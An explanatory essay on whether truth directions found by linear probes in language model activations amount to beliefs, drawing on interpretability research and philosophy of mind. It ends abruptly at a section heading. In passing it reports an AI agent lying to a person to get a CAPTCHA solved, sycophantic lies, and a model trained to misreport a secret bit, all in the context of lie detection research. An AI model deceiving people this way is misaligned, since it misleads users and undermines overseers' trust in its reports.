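# Can a Direction in a Neural Network's Activations Be a Belief?

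## Truth probes and the step from a direction to a belief

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a sentence is true from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the sentence. Researchers have built many such probes since 2022, and the better ones classify simple statements with few errors. They can do this because the activations for true sentences and those for false sentences lie apart along some line through the space of possible activations. The direction of that line is called a truth direction.

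Some researchers go further and treat the direction as a record of what the model believes. Whether this is justified is partly a question for philosophy of mind, because it depends on what makes a state of a brain or computer represent something and what more a representation needs to be a belief.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. The text enters as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network turns each token into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then recomputes. Each layer computes a token's new list from its previous list and those of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's list to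 assign a probability to every possible next token. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*).

An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations consists of 4,096 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, called the activation space of that layer. A direction in this space is a fixed set of proportions for changing the numbers (two units up on the first, one unit down on the second, and so on). A direction also ranks activations by how far along it they lie.

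The idea that directions might carry meaning goes back at least to 2013, when researchers found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". In 2022, Elhage and colleagues popularised its modern form, the linear representation hypothesis, according to which neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 16 papers that used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025, and found that researchers use it in different senses. The strong reading, that every feature is a direction, is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak reading, that some features are directions, is easy to support and very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind has a definite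 meaning only once someone specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. The claim that truth is a direction therefore needs its own evidence, and finding that sentiment or grammatical gender forms a direction in some model does not provide it.

### How a linear probe works

The experimenters begin with sentences labelled 1 for true or 0 for false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (1) and "Rome is the name of a country" (0). They run each sentence through the model and save one activation, usually the one for the last token at a middle or late layer. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain that the last token is used because information in these models flows only forwards. In "The earth is round", the activation for "The" can't contain anything about roundness, while the activation for "round" can draw on the whole sentence.

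The probe is separate from the model, which stays unchanged throughout. A linear probe computes a score

s(h) = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot means: multiply each number in h by the matching number in w, and add up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and the experimenters read σ(s(h)) as the probability that the sentence is true. The list w is itself a direction in activation space. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define the truth direction at a layer as exactly this w.

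Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A sentence with the activation (1.5, 0.5) scores 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and σ(2.5) is about 0.92, so the probe classifies it as true. A sentence with the activation (−1, 1) scores −2 − 1 = −3, and σ(−3) is about 0.05, so the probe classifies it as false. The point (2.5, 2.5) also scores 2.5, because the step to it from (1.5, 0.5) is at right angles to w. A linear probe ignores all differences at right angles to w, which in Llama-3.1-8B span 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions.

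Training finds w and b. In logistic regression, the usual method, the computer starts from arbitrary values, compares the probe's output p with the label y for each sentence, and adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to w. If the activation (−1, 1) came from a false sentence, the error is only −0.05 and w hardly changes. If it came from a true sentence, the error would be 0.95 and the correction would move w strongly towards (−1, 1). A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the false sentences from the average activation of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that this difference in means classifies about as well in larger models. For the two points above it gives (2.5, −0.5), which also sorts both points correctly but is about 15 degrees away from (2, −1), so the same data can yield more than one truth direction.

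A probe's success on its training sentences means little, because in 4,096 dimensions a linear probe can separate almost any 4,097 points, even if they are labeled at random, and typical datasets are smaller than that. Researchers therefore test a probe on sentences it was not trained on, preferably on a new topic. Many report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

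The labels come from atlases, company lists and the periodic table, so they record how the world is. If a model has a geographical fact wrong, the label still follows the atlas, and a probe that tracked the model's opinion would be scored as wrong. Marks and Tegmark reduced this problem by using only statements that their models very probably had right, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false). On such statements, the truth and what the model takes to be true should nearly always agree, so the result cannot show which of the two the probe has found.

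### Where truth probes came from

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes by training them on the activations of two image-recognition networks. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) looked for a truth direction in language models without labels, using the logical relation between a statement and its negation. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used 6,084 labelled sentences on six topics, holding back each topic in turn for testing. Average accuracy was between 71 and 83 per cent, depending on the model. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it did not identify a direction. Marks and Tegmark studied the direction itself, and also changed activations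 along it to see whether the model's judgements of true and false changed accordingly.

People wanted truth probes to serve as a kind of lie detector. Language models sometimes output falsehoods because they lack information and sometimes, it seems, despite having it. Marks and Tegmark cite a case documented by OpenAI, in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to be someone with impaired vision. Its private notes included the sentence "I should not reveal that I am a robot". There are few cases with such notes, and it is usually impossible to tell an error from a deception by the output alone. A probe that detected what the model takes to be true would, in principle, distinguish the two.

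*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a network trained to predict text would separate true from false at all. The researchers trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts. Over a longer period it learned to separate true from false linearly, and its predictions of later tokens improved. On this account, a network can learn to separate true from false merely because doing so helps it predict what comes next.

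Later work shows that "the truth direction" is at best shorthand. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five sorts of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) in Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe worked well on the other four sorts, but did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all these domains together, including sycophantic lies, did well on each of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that general and narrow truth directions coexist. Poulis and colleagues found that the direction also depends on the layer and the task. It appears in early layers for simple facts and much later for arithmetic.

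### Proposition, attitude, content and vehicle

Philosophers distinguish a belief's content, which is a proposition, from the attitude a person takes towards it. Suppose Maria opens the fridge, finds an empty carton and comes to believe that the milk has run out. The proposition she believes is something true or false that different sentences can express, such as "The milk has run out", "There is no milk left" or a translation into Spanish. Believing is her attitude towards that proposition. Her flatmate Omar, who has not looked in the fridge, may take a different attitude to the same proposition, such as fearing that the milk has run out or supposing that it has while he thinks about breakfast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief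 as the attitude of regarding something as true.

The other two terms, content and vehicle, describe the state in Maria's head. Its content is what it represents, which is that the milk has run out. Its vehicle is the physical state that carries this content, presumably some pattern of activity or connection in her brain. If she writes "no milk" on a note, the ink is another vehicle with the same content. You could measure every physical property of the ink without learning what the note means. A belief also need not be true, so Maria still believes the milk has run out even if there is a second carton behind the juice.

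An activation in a language model is a candidate vehicle, and a probe measures one fact about it, its position along the direction w. To call the result a belief is to attribute both a content and an attitude to that vehicle. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses the importance of the attitude. A system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal, though the proposition may be the same in both.

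### Four steps from separation to belief

Researchers differ widely in how much they infer from a probe. Azaria and Mitchell wrote of extracting a model's "internal belief", while Burns and colleagues kept the word "beliefs" in quotation marks. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, fitted a linear readout while asking models whether a proposed answer was correct. When they asked whether it was incorrect instead, the readout's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650. It recovered to 0.802 after they removed from the readout a few directions that vary with the instructions. They call what remains the model's judgment, which they describe as surviving even when the model's stated verdict is wrong. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a model to misreport a secret bit to a rival and found that suitably trained probes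 could still recover the bit perfectly. Jayabahu calls this a finding about decodability, "not about belief or use".

Both results rest on a linear readout of activations, and an inference separates the cautious description from the bold one. Written out, it has four steps:

1. A direction in activation space separates true statements from false ones.
2. So the network represents something along that direction.
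3. So what it represents is truth.
4. So the network believes the statements on the true side.

Each step can fail on its own. The first is an experimental claim, and it fails whenever a direction sorts one set of sentences correctly but not another, as happened with the sycophantic lies.

Even if a probe separates true from false statements perfectly, the direction it finds may not represent truth. The wear on a stair carpet shows which side people walk on, but the carpet does not represent where they walk. Chalmers reports a similar worry about probes, that correlations are easy to find. He thinks interventions such as those of Marks and Tegmark strengthen the case for representation, because they test whether changing the activation changes what the model does.

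The third step can fail even when the network does represent something, because what it represents may not be truth. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" using their uncontroversial statements. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that earlier probes failed when the word "not" was added to statements.

A network could register that a sentence is true, or treat it as true for one passage of text, and still lack the attitude that Mandelbaum and Ballarini define. A printed answer key marks statements as true, usually correctly, but has no beliefs. Similarly, when Omar supposes that the milk has run out, he treats a proposition as true for the moment without believing it.

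A failure at any of these points would leave the inference unsupported, but the network might still have beliefs in a form that no single direction captures. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many accounts of belief require no internal marker of truth. Decision theorists, for example, have long derived a person's beliefs from preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein favour looking inside language models on practical grounds, because a model's behaviour offers less evidence than a person's and researchers can inspect its activations.

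## Which part of the network would be the belief

Suppose a truth probe gives "Paris is the capital of France" a high score, and a researcher concludes that the model believes it. The researcher could mean that the belief is the truth direction itself, the position of this statement's activation along it, the information about Paris in the network's weights, or the state of the whole system. The weights are the numbers the network uses to compute its activations. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text the model processes.

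We can compare the candidates in three situations: someone asks the model whether Paris is the capital of France, the model is processing a recipe for lentil soup, or the model is off and its weights are stored on a disk. A person's belief lasts through situations like these. Maria believes that Paris is the capital of France while she answers a quiz question about it, while she cooks and while she sleeps.

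| Candidate | Asked about Paris | Processing a soup recipe | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction | The same as for every other statement | The same | No activations to measure along it |
| The statement's position | On the true side | Does not exist | Does not exist |
| The weights | Contain the information about Paris | Contain the same information | Unchanged in the file |
| The whole system | Answers "yes" | Would answer "yes" if asked | Would answer "yes" if someone loaded it and asked |

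The direction is the weakest candidate. It is the same for "Paris is the capital of France" and "Tripoli is a city in Libya". If it were the belief about Paris, it would also be the belief about Tripoli, and no model could have one belief without the other. At most, the direction corresponds to something many beliefs share, such as the attitude of taking a statement to be true. The rest of the activation must represent what the statement is about.

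The position along the direction belongs to one statement, but it exists only while that statement is in the model's input. When the input is a soup recipe, the model computes activations for "lentils" and "simmer" but none for a sentence about Paris. If the position were the belief, the model would gain the belief whenever someone typed that sentence and lose it soon afterwards.

The weights last, and they must contain something about Paris, because the model can answer the question without looking anything up. But the same weights also produce its answers about Tripoli and soup, so anyone who identifies the belief with the weights still has to say which part or property of them concerns Paris.

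The fourth candidate, the model as a whole, avoids this problem. People ordinarily say that Maria believes something, not that part of her brain does. Similarly, the model might believe that Paris is the capital of France because of how it tends to answer and act, which is roughly what dispositionalists say about belief in general. A probe's score would then be evidence of a belief, as a high temperature is evidence of an infection. "The direction is a belief" would be false even if the probe never made a mistake.

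### Occurrent judgement and dispositional belief

A dispositional belief persists while it is not in use, as when Chalmers is asleep and still believes that Paris is the capital of France. An occurrent judgement is the act of taking something to be true at a given moment, as when he actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights dispositional ones. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, had proposed much the same division for simpler networks, explaining dispositional beliefs by connection strengths and occurrent ones by the current pattern of activation.

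If this is right, a truth probe reads the wrong part of the network to detect dispositional beliefs, since it reads only activations. At most, it measures the model's judgment of the sentence the experimenter supplied. Even if the score is high, the model may have had no belief on the matter beforehand. You can work out that 17 × 23 = 391, for example, but you probably didn't believe it a minute ago. A model may likewise judge a sentence by combining other information when the sentence comes in.

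A probe also works only on sentences that someone has written, so it can't produce a list of what a model believes, let alone the running record of a system's attitudes that Chalmers calls thought logging.

Many verdicts are better evidence of a standing belief than one. If "Paris is the capital of France", "France's capital is Paris" and a French translation all score high in many different contexts, something lasting in the weights probably explains the pattern. Chalmers reasons similarly that a model may well have a belief if it consistently gives the same answer, even a wrong one. If its answer changes with the wording of the question, it seems to make different judgements at different times and to have no stable belief.

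A network could be perfectly consistent without storing the proposition separately in its weights, just as you can get 391 every time you multiply 17 by 23 without having memorized the answer. Whether anything in the weights corresponds to a single belief is therefore a separate question. Philosophers were arguing about it in 1990, using a network with 21 units.

### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument

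Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that a network can answer questions correctly while nothing in it corresponds to any particular belief. Connectionism models the mind with neural networks, and folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. They concluded that if the mind works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs, but they did not claim that the mind does work like that.

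Their first premise is that folk psychology is committed to what they call propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable and causally active. Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are semantically interpretable because each has a content, which we use to predict what people will do. Someone who believes that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learns that there is snow, will typically come to believe that the train will be late.

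They illustrate causal activity with Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. According to folk psychology, there is a fact about which belief he used, and the other may have played no part.

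Older computer models of memory fit this picture easily. In a semantic network, for instance, each proposition has its own labelled node, which a programmer can delete without disturbing the others.

The second premise is that some neural networks are different. Ramsey and colleagues built one, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on ten true statements, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They encoded each statement as a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for what it is said to have. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network could then classify some statements that were not in its training set. It classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

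Network A has 68 connections, 64 from the inputs to the hidden units and four from the hidden units to the output. An input of 0 contributes nothing, so "Dogs have fur", which is encoded with eight 1s, uses 36 of the connections. "Dogs have paws" (11000011 00110011) also uses 36, including 28 that "Dogs have fur" uses. No group of connections belongs to one statement. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in producing an answer.

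They then trained a second network, Network B, on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no part of the difference corresponded to the added proposition. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could find no feature of units and connections that such networks have in common. Folk psychology, by contrast, treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group.

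The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Network B was trained separately instead of by adding a statement to Network A. If the two runs started from different random weights, as training runs usually do, the networks would probably have differed in many places even if they had learned identical statements. The overlap within Network A is better evidence that the information is spread out.

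Ramsey and colleagues infer from the two premises that if networks of this kind are the best models of human memory, beliefs do not exist. Belief would then be like phlogiston, a substance chemists once used to explain burning and later concluded did not exist. But a theory can also be badly wrong about things that do exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding which kind of case belief would be is a judgement call. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, came to think that the claim that there are no beliefs is probably neither true nor false, because nothing settles what would make it true.

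### Looking for separate beliefs in the activations

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden but discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument. Several philosophers suggested looking for one in the activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12). These values define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, which one could take to be the separate state that the weights seem to lack.

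Ramsey and colleagues replied that activation patterns don't last as long as beliefs do. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. You also have an enormous number of beliefs at once, while their network has only one activation pattern at a time.

Ramsey and colleagues saw a problem with treating a belief as the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. Such a disposition lasts, as a sugar cube remains soluble when there is no water nearby. But the dispositions in Network A all depend on overlapping sets of weights, and Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to say that one of them had contributed to an inference while another had not. If Clouseau's beliefs were dispositions of this kind, we could not say that he had drawn a conclusion from his belief about the train and not from his belief about the hotel.

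The objection about having only one pattern at a time has less force against a language model, which computes an activation for every token at every layer. After a page about Paris and Tripoli, it has activations for both cities that it can use to compute the next token. Chalmers describes probes, built by Feng and colleagues in 2024, that recover several propositions from a model's activations after it has read a short text. One probe finds people's names, another finds countries, and a third matches the names to the countries, which gives propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The activations that encode these propositions are good candidates for separate states with separate contents, though they last only as long as the text remains in the model's input.

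The same content may also not always produce the same pattern. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, discusses a network of Smolensky's in which the pattern for coffee changes with the situation being represented. One solution is to attach content to a region of activation space instead of a point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shea proposed in 2007 that the clustering of activation patterns carries content. The encyclopedia also reports that Laakso and Cottrell found strongly similar activation patterns in networks of different structures trained on the same task. If so, networks that store the same information may have something in common even when their weights look unrelated.

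Andy Clark's reply, as Stich describes it, doesn't depend on finding a separate pattern. Clark thought that a belief causes an action if the person would not have performed the action without it. If I see a car crash and dial 999, my belief that there has been a crash caused the call, but my belief that cats have fur didn't, because I would have dialled without it. Stich answers with a case in which Clouseau relies on his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly rule out the train belief as the cause.

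Egan argues that a representation spread over many connections could have effects of its own even if no separate part of the network corresponds to it. Similarly, the gene for sickle cell anaemia has a distinct effect on the body, even if the chemical structure that realises it has no distinct role in biochemistry. *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel's reply to Ramsey and colleagues (online 2008), offers a counterexample to the claim that representations sharing the same units and connections must all be active together. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single spread-out representation. It answers the original argument only if the separately active features are the same ones that are spread out. If each representation also had its own part of the network, the example would be closer to a semantic network.

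Truth directions help defenders of belief in one respect, by showing that a network whose weights look tangled can have activations with a simple, interpretable structure. When Marks and Tegmark moved an activation along the direction, the model's judgement changed too, so the activation's position along the direction appears to affect the judgement causally.

But this order does not separate one proposition from another. "The hotel is closed" and "The train is out of service" could have exactly the same score on the truth direction. To tell them apart, one would have to combine the score with whatever else in the activations identifies the hotel or the train.

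An experimenter could try this on a language model. After giving it Clouseau's evidence, they could shift the activations for the hotel statement towards "false", then those for the train statement, then both, and see when the model stops concluding that the butler is lying. If shifting the train statement changed the conclusion but shifting the hotel statement did not, that would be good evidence that the model had relied on the train statement. If the conclusion changed only when both were shifted, Stich's problem would remain, because the model might have used one statement and fallen back on the other. Either result would concern judgements about a text the model had just read, and would not show how its weights store what it learned in training.

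### Changing one fact in a trained model

Editing a trained model's weights allows a more direct test than comparing Network A with Network B. Researchers can change the model's answer to one question and see what else changes. Egan points out that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he will usually also stop believing that he unplugged something. A successful edit should likewise carry over to paraphrases and to whatever follows from the new belief, while leaving unrelated beliefs as they were.

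Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) tested edits in this way in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* One of their examples is an edit that changes whether the model labels "A viper is a vertebrate" as true. The edit should also change the label for "Vipers are vertebrates" and have the appropriate effect on "A viper has a brain". It should not affect "A viper is venomous", which is about the same animal but logically independent, or "Chile is a country".

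The models were small even for the time, with about 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). Before any editing, the consistency of their answers across paraphrases was already below 70 per cent. Several edits in a row worked much less well than one, although Hase and colleagues improved the results by training their editing method on sequences of edits. They also changed the models' beliefs one by one and recorded which other beliefs changed as a result. Many of the connections they found were nonsensical, and some beliefs affected a large fraction of the others.

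We would expect this if the facts share their weights, as in Network A. It is not conclusive, because a clumsy edit can also damage facts that the model stores separately, just as a large eraser can rub out the words next to the one you meant to remove.

A year later, Meng and colleagues tried to find out where a model stores a fact before changing it. Chalmers describes their method, causal tracing, as they applied it to GPT-J, a language model:

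1. They gave the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continued with "Paris", and saved the activations.
2. They ran it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that it no longer produced "Paris".
3. They put back some of the saved activations, a few at a time, to see which ones restored the answer.

The activations at the last token in the last layer mattered most, as expected, because the output comes directly from them. The next most important activations were in one of the middle layers. Meng and colleagues thought this layer was crucial to how the model represents the fact, and adjusted its weights until the model answered "Rome". The edited model's related answers also fit the change. For example, its travel advice for seeing the Eiffel Tower was to fly to Rome.

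At first glance, this counts against Ramsey and colleagues. Researchers can deliberately change a lasting state, and the change has sensible effects on answers they did not train directly. This state looks much more like Henry's belief about the car keys than anything in Network A does.

Tests by other researchers in 2022, which Chalmers also cites, showed that such edits carry over poorly to other wordings. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Edits also seemed to depend on particular words, since the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could normally use the belief in both directions, and a bilingual person could use it in both languages. Meng and colleagues may therefore have changed something closer to an association from the words "The Eiffel Tower"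 to "Rome" than to a belief with a proposition as its content.

Causal tracing is also weaker evidence about where a fact is stored than the word "locate" implies. Restoring an activation at a middle layer can bring back "Paris" because the information passes through that layer, even if other layers helped to supply it. All these results come from models released in 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how larger, more recent models store facts. For the older models, they suggest something between the two pictures in the 1990 debate. The weights were organised enough for researchers to change one answer and some of its consequences, but what they changed lacked the generality of a belief.

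Truth probes could make such tests more informative. After an edit, a researcher could check whether "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has moved to the true side of the direction, along with "Rome has a tower called the Eiffel Tower" and an Italian translation. If all three moved and unrelated statements did not, that would be evidence of a standing state whose content is the proposition. If only sentences beginning with "The Eiffel Tower" moved, the edit would have changed an association between words.

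## Information an observer can decode and information the network uses

Even if such an edit moved every wording of "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to the true side of the direction, we still wouldn't know whether the model used that information to answer anything. Neuroscientists faced the same question when they began training classifiers on brain scans.

### The decoder's dictum

In a simple decoding experiment, a volunteer in a scanner looks at striped patterns that tilt one way or the other. The scanner measures activity in many small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. The experimenters train a linear classifier on part of the data to predict the tilt from the voxels, then test it on the rest. If it does better than chance, they often conclude that this part of the brain represents the tilt. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the principle behind this conclusion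 the decoder's dictum: if you can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, you have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Anyone who infers from a truth direction that a network represents truth relies on the same principle, with activations in place of voxels.

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct a reasonable argument for the dictum. If a brain region represents the tilt in some code, other parts of the brain must be able to decode it. Many neuroscientists think those parts decode it by adding up weighted signals, roughly as a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier can read the tilt in one step, a neuron receiving the same signals could too. People who argue this way distrust non-linear classifiers because they can extract information that the brain could not.

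Ritchie and colleagues think linear classifiers have the same fault. They call them "informationally greedy" because a classifier will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In their best example, most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1, the primary visual cortex, do. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+. Someone who relied on decoding accuracy would wrongly pick V1 as the area more responsive to motion. Decoding can also miss information that the brain represents. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of faces from scans of certain areas in macaques, although recordings from single neurons show that those areas represent it strongly.

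Decoding can succeed even when the brain and the experimenter use different codes. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary form of numbers (1101 for 13) from features of their decimal form. The decoding works because each form determines the other, so its success can't show which form a system uses.

A natural repair is to require that the decoded information also predict behaviour. Williams and colleagues decoded the category of a shape from activity in two visual areas while volunteers judged the shapes. In one of these areas, they could decode the category only when the volunteer answered correctly, which suggests that this area alone guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues consider this kind of evidence valuable but insufficient, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. They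 are more hopeful about tests that predict behaviour in detail. For example, people took longer to categorise an object when the brain activity it produced lay closer to the classifier's boundary. A similar test for a truth probe would check whether a statement's distance along the direction predicts how likely the model is to answer "TRUE".

The dictum is somewhat more reliable for language models than for brains. A typical voxel is much larger than the columns of cells that encode tilt, and neuroscientists disagree about why tilt can be decoded from voxels at all. In a language model, researchers can read every activation exactly, and the next layer does take weighted sums of the activations after rescaling them. But training has fixed the weights in those sums, whereas a probe can use any weights. A successful linear probe therefore shows that later layers could easily have read the information,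 but not that they do.

### How cheap separation is

The freedom to choose any weights matters more than one might expect. Take a linear probe without the bias term b, so that its boundary passes through the origin. There are 2^N ways to label N points as true or false. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of them such a probe can reproduce in d dimensions:

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

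The points must be in general position, here meaning that no point is a sum of multiples of d − 1 or fewer of the others. For three points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings. If the points lie at 0, 60 and 120 degrees as seen from the origin, the two labellings that fail are those in which the middle point has a different label from both its neighbours. For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings.

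In general, a probe in d dimensions can reproduce every labelling of up to d points and exactly half the labellings of 2d points. In 4,096 dimensions, it can reproduce every labelling of 4,096 sentences and half the labellings of 8,192. (A bias term acts like one extra dimension, so a probe with one can reproduce every labelling of 4,097 sentences.) The proportion drops sharply around 2d, from more than 99.99 per cent of labellings with 7,800 sentences to less than 0.01 per cent with 8,600. A collection the size of Azaria and Mitchell's, with 6,084 sentences, is well below 8,192. If the activations were in general position, a linear probe could separate the true sentences from the false ones perfectly, and it could almost certainly fit randomly assigned labels perfectly too.

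Real activations are less scattered than this, since those for sentences on the same topic tend to lie close together. A probe would also need extreme weights to fit some labellings. Still, the count explains why a probe's success on its training sentences means little.

### What held-out data and control tasks repair

Testing on new sentences removes this problem. A probe that has perfectly fitted labels assigned by coin toss will still get only about half of the new labels right. If a probe does much better than that, some regularity must connect the activations with the labels. But the probe itself may have done much of the computation that gets from one to the other.

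Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. Such a probe could score well by memorising each word's usual label. Testing it on new sentences doesn't rule this out, because most of their words also appear in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang therefore created a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary was given a random label, so that "cat" was always 37 and "ran" was always 10. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

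| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes score about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have achieved most of its score by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang also tried a linear probe on an untrained network that processed ELMo's word vectors. The probe scored 96.3 per cent, although the network had learned nothing about how words combine.

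A control task for truth might give each city a random label, so that every sentence about Tripoli is labeled "true" and every sentence about Rome "false", and then test the probe on new sentences about the same cities. If the probe did well, its accuracy on the real truth labels might also depend partly on the city names. Azaria and Mitchell partly guard against this by testing on a topic left out of training, where most of the names are new.

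A selective probe shows that the information was easy to read from the activations, but the network may have ignored it or already finished using it. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on nested logical expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)", with up to 31 steps. The model got 99 per cent of the final answers right when it wrote out each step, and 59 per cent when it had to answer at once. They trained probes to recover the result of each step. They also measured how well the activations for true and false results were separated without training a probe, by calculating how many randomly chosen dimensions were needed to keep them apart.

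The separation peaked just before the model wrote down a result, fell almost to the level expected by chance, and rose again when a later step needed that result. But the trained probes stayed above 90 per cent accuracy for the next two steps. Chun and colleagues use "retention" for what the probes detect and "readiness" for the short-lived separation. They did not edit the activations, so their results do not prove that the model was unable to use a result between the peaks, though they cast doubt on whether a probe's accuracy shows when a model is using the information the probe decodes.

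### The uncle with bad stock tips

Levinstein and Herrmann give an example in which you can get perfect information from someone but would be wrong to conclude that he believes it. Suppose you forecast share prices, and everything you know about shares comes from your uncle, who is always wrong. When he expects a price to rise, it falls. You forecast the opposite of whatever he tells you, so you are always right.

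If you base your share forecasts entirely on your uncle's opinions, always predicting the opposite of what he thinks, anyone who knows your method can work out his opinions from your forecasts. But the forecasts aren't his beliefs. When you predict that a share will fall, he believes it will rise and buys it.

Training adjusts a truth probe to match the labels, whatever the network itself does with the information. If the network consistently treated certain falsehoods as true, a probe trained on correct labels could learn to reverse that classification. The probe's probabilities can also differ from the network's. Suppose your uncle predicts whether prices will rise, and he is wrong nine times out of ten. When he predicts a rise, you should give it a 10 per cent chance, however confident he is. Similarly, a probe's output of 0.9 reflects how reliable a signal is as a guide to the labels,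 which need not be the network's credence, or degree of belief.

To test whether a network uses the information in an activation, you can change the activation and see what happens to the output. Similarly, you could learn what an investor believes about a share by watching what he buys, but you would learn more by changing his mind about the share and seeing whether he changes his order.

### Harding's three criteria

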